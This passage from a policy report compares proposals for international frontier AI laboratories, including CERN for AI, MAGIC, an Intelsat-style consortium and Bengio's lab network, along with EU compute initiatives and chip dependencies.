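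Restrictions can also create a new competitor. In the 1970s the United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a Franco-German communications satellite, only if its owners didn't use it commercially. The French government cited this as a reason for Europe to build its own rocket, Ariane. If Bessent is right about the H200, China has likewise concluded that it should make its own chips.

### Joint laboratories

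Some researchers want countries to build frontier AI together so that no single country controls it. Their proposals differ most in how a joint project would cope with losing its largest member.

| Model | Who pays | Who controls access | If the largest member left |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | Mainly European governments, with companies as partners | The member states | The others would have to replace its money |
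| MAGIC | Member states, with no set formula | A treaty body that vets researchers | Its monopoly on advanced AI would probably collapse |
| Intelsat | Members, in proportion to their use | A board with votes weighted by investment | The others could take over its share but might lose its technology |
| Bengio's network | Governments, through several non-profit laboratories | The laboratories, under shared rules | The other laboratories could continue |

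Several plans go by the name "CERN for AI." In January 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a detailed one, with an estimated cost of €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. That is about €10 billion to €12 billion a year, less than 2 percent of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026.

A joint laboratory with a smaller budget could still be useful. By the formula above, a laboratory with a fiftieth of the leader's computing power would be about 18 months behind if its methods were as good. But if its computing power stayed fixed while the leader's kept growing, it would fall about seven months further behind each year. Governments are used to paying CERN a fairly steady budget, whereas a frontier AI laboratory would need one that grew very quickly.

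*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a laboratory with the sole right to develop advanced AI. Members would ban large training runs everywhere else and refuse to sell chips to countries that didn't join. *Taking control* (2023) combines MAGIC with a worldwide limit on computing power. Staff would work on isolated computers, and the laboratory would check research for dangers before sharing it, even with member countries.

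The proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would remove any national lead by design, but the leading country would have to agree to it first. Hausenloy and colleagues expect it to start with national bans in the United States and a few other countries, and do not discuss whether this is politically feasible. If the United States later left, it could restart its frontier programme with more chips than any other country, while the remaining members would have closed theirs.

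The ban would also be hard to introduce now. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10^24 calculations per training run. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, took about four times that many. The limit would have to keep falling, too. If efficiency triples every year, developers can reach the same capability three years later with a twenty-seventh of the computing power.

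Intelsat, which ran the first global communications satellite system, was designed to give the leading country a reason to share. It began in 1964 with 11 countries, and the American member held about 61 percent of the shares. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped each member at 40 percent of the board's votes. In 2025 William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought suggested Intelsat as a model for an international project to build advanced AI.

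The United States never left Intelsat, but in 1984 the Reagan administration decided to allow private American competitors. In 2000 Congress pressed Intelsat to become a private company, which it did the following year. An AI version of Intelsat could face similar pressure much sooner, because the American competitors already exist.

In 2023, Yoshua Bengio proposed a network of non-profit laboratories in several countries that would study safe AI and defences against dangerous systems, and share sensitive results with one another without making them public. Hausenloy and colleagues, who cite Bengio, consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as an alternative to MAGIC's single site. They warn that although it would allow more varied research, it would be harder to secure and control.

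A network of laboratories best withstands the loss of a member because each laboratory keeps its own staff and equipment. It also avoids relying on a single research plan, though the laboratories would duplicate some work. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal, with about $30 million from donors. That is enough to study safer designs but far too little to test them at the scale of the largest models.

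European governments have so far chosen to share computers and link existing research centres. In November 2025 the European Commission launched a €107 million pilot of RAISE, a "virtual institute" for AI in science. The EU also plans up to five AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and a €20 billion fund to support them. In January 2026 EU governments changed the rules of their joint supercomputing programme to allow the gigafactories. The EU can pay up to 17 percent of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, national governments must contribute at least as much, and companies are expected to provide most of the rest.

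These projects could survive any one European government losing interest, but they would still need American-designed chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have put limits on chip sales to 17 of the EU's 27 members, including Poland. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply.

Europe has some power in return, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. This mutual dependence resembles the arrangement that kept Russia and the United States together on the space station. It might protect a European laboratory better than any treaty clause, as long as the Dutch government was willing to risk ASML's business for the laboratory.
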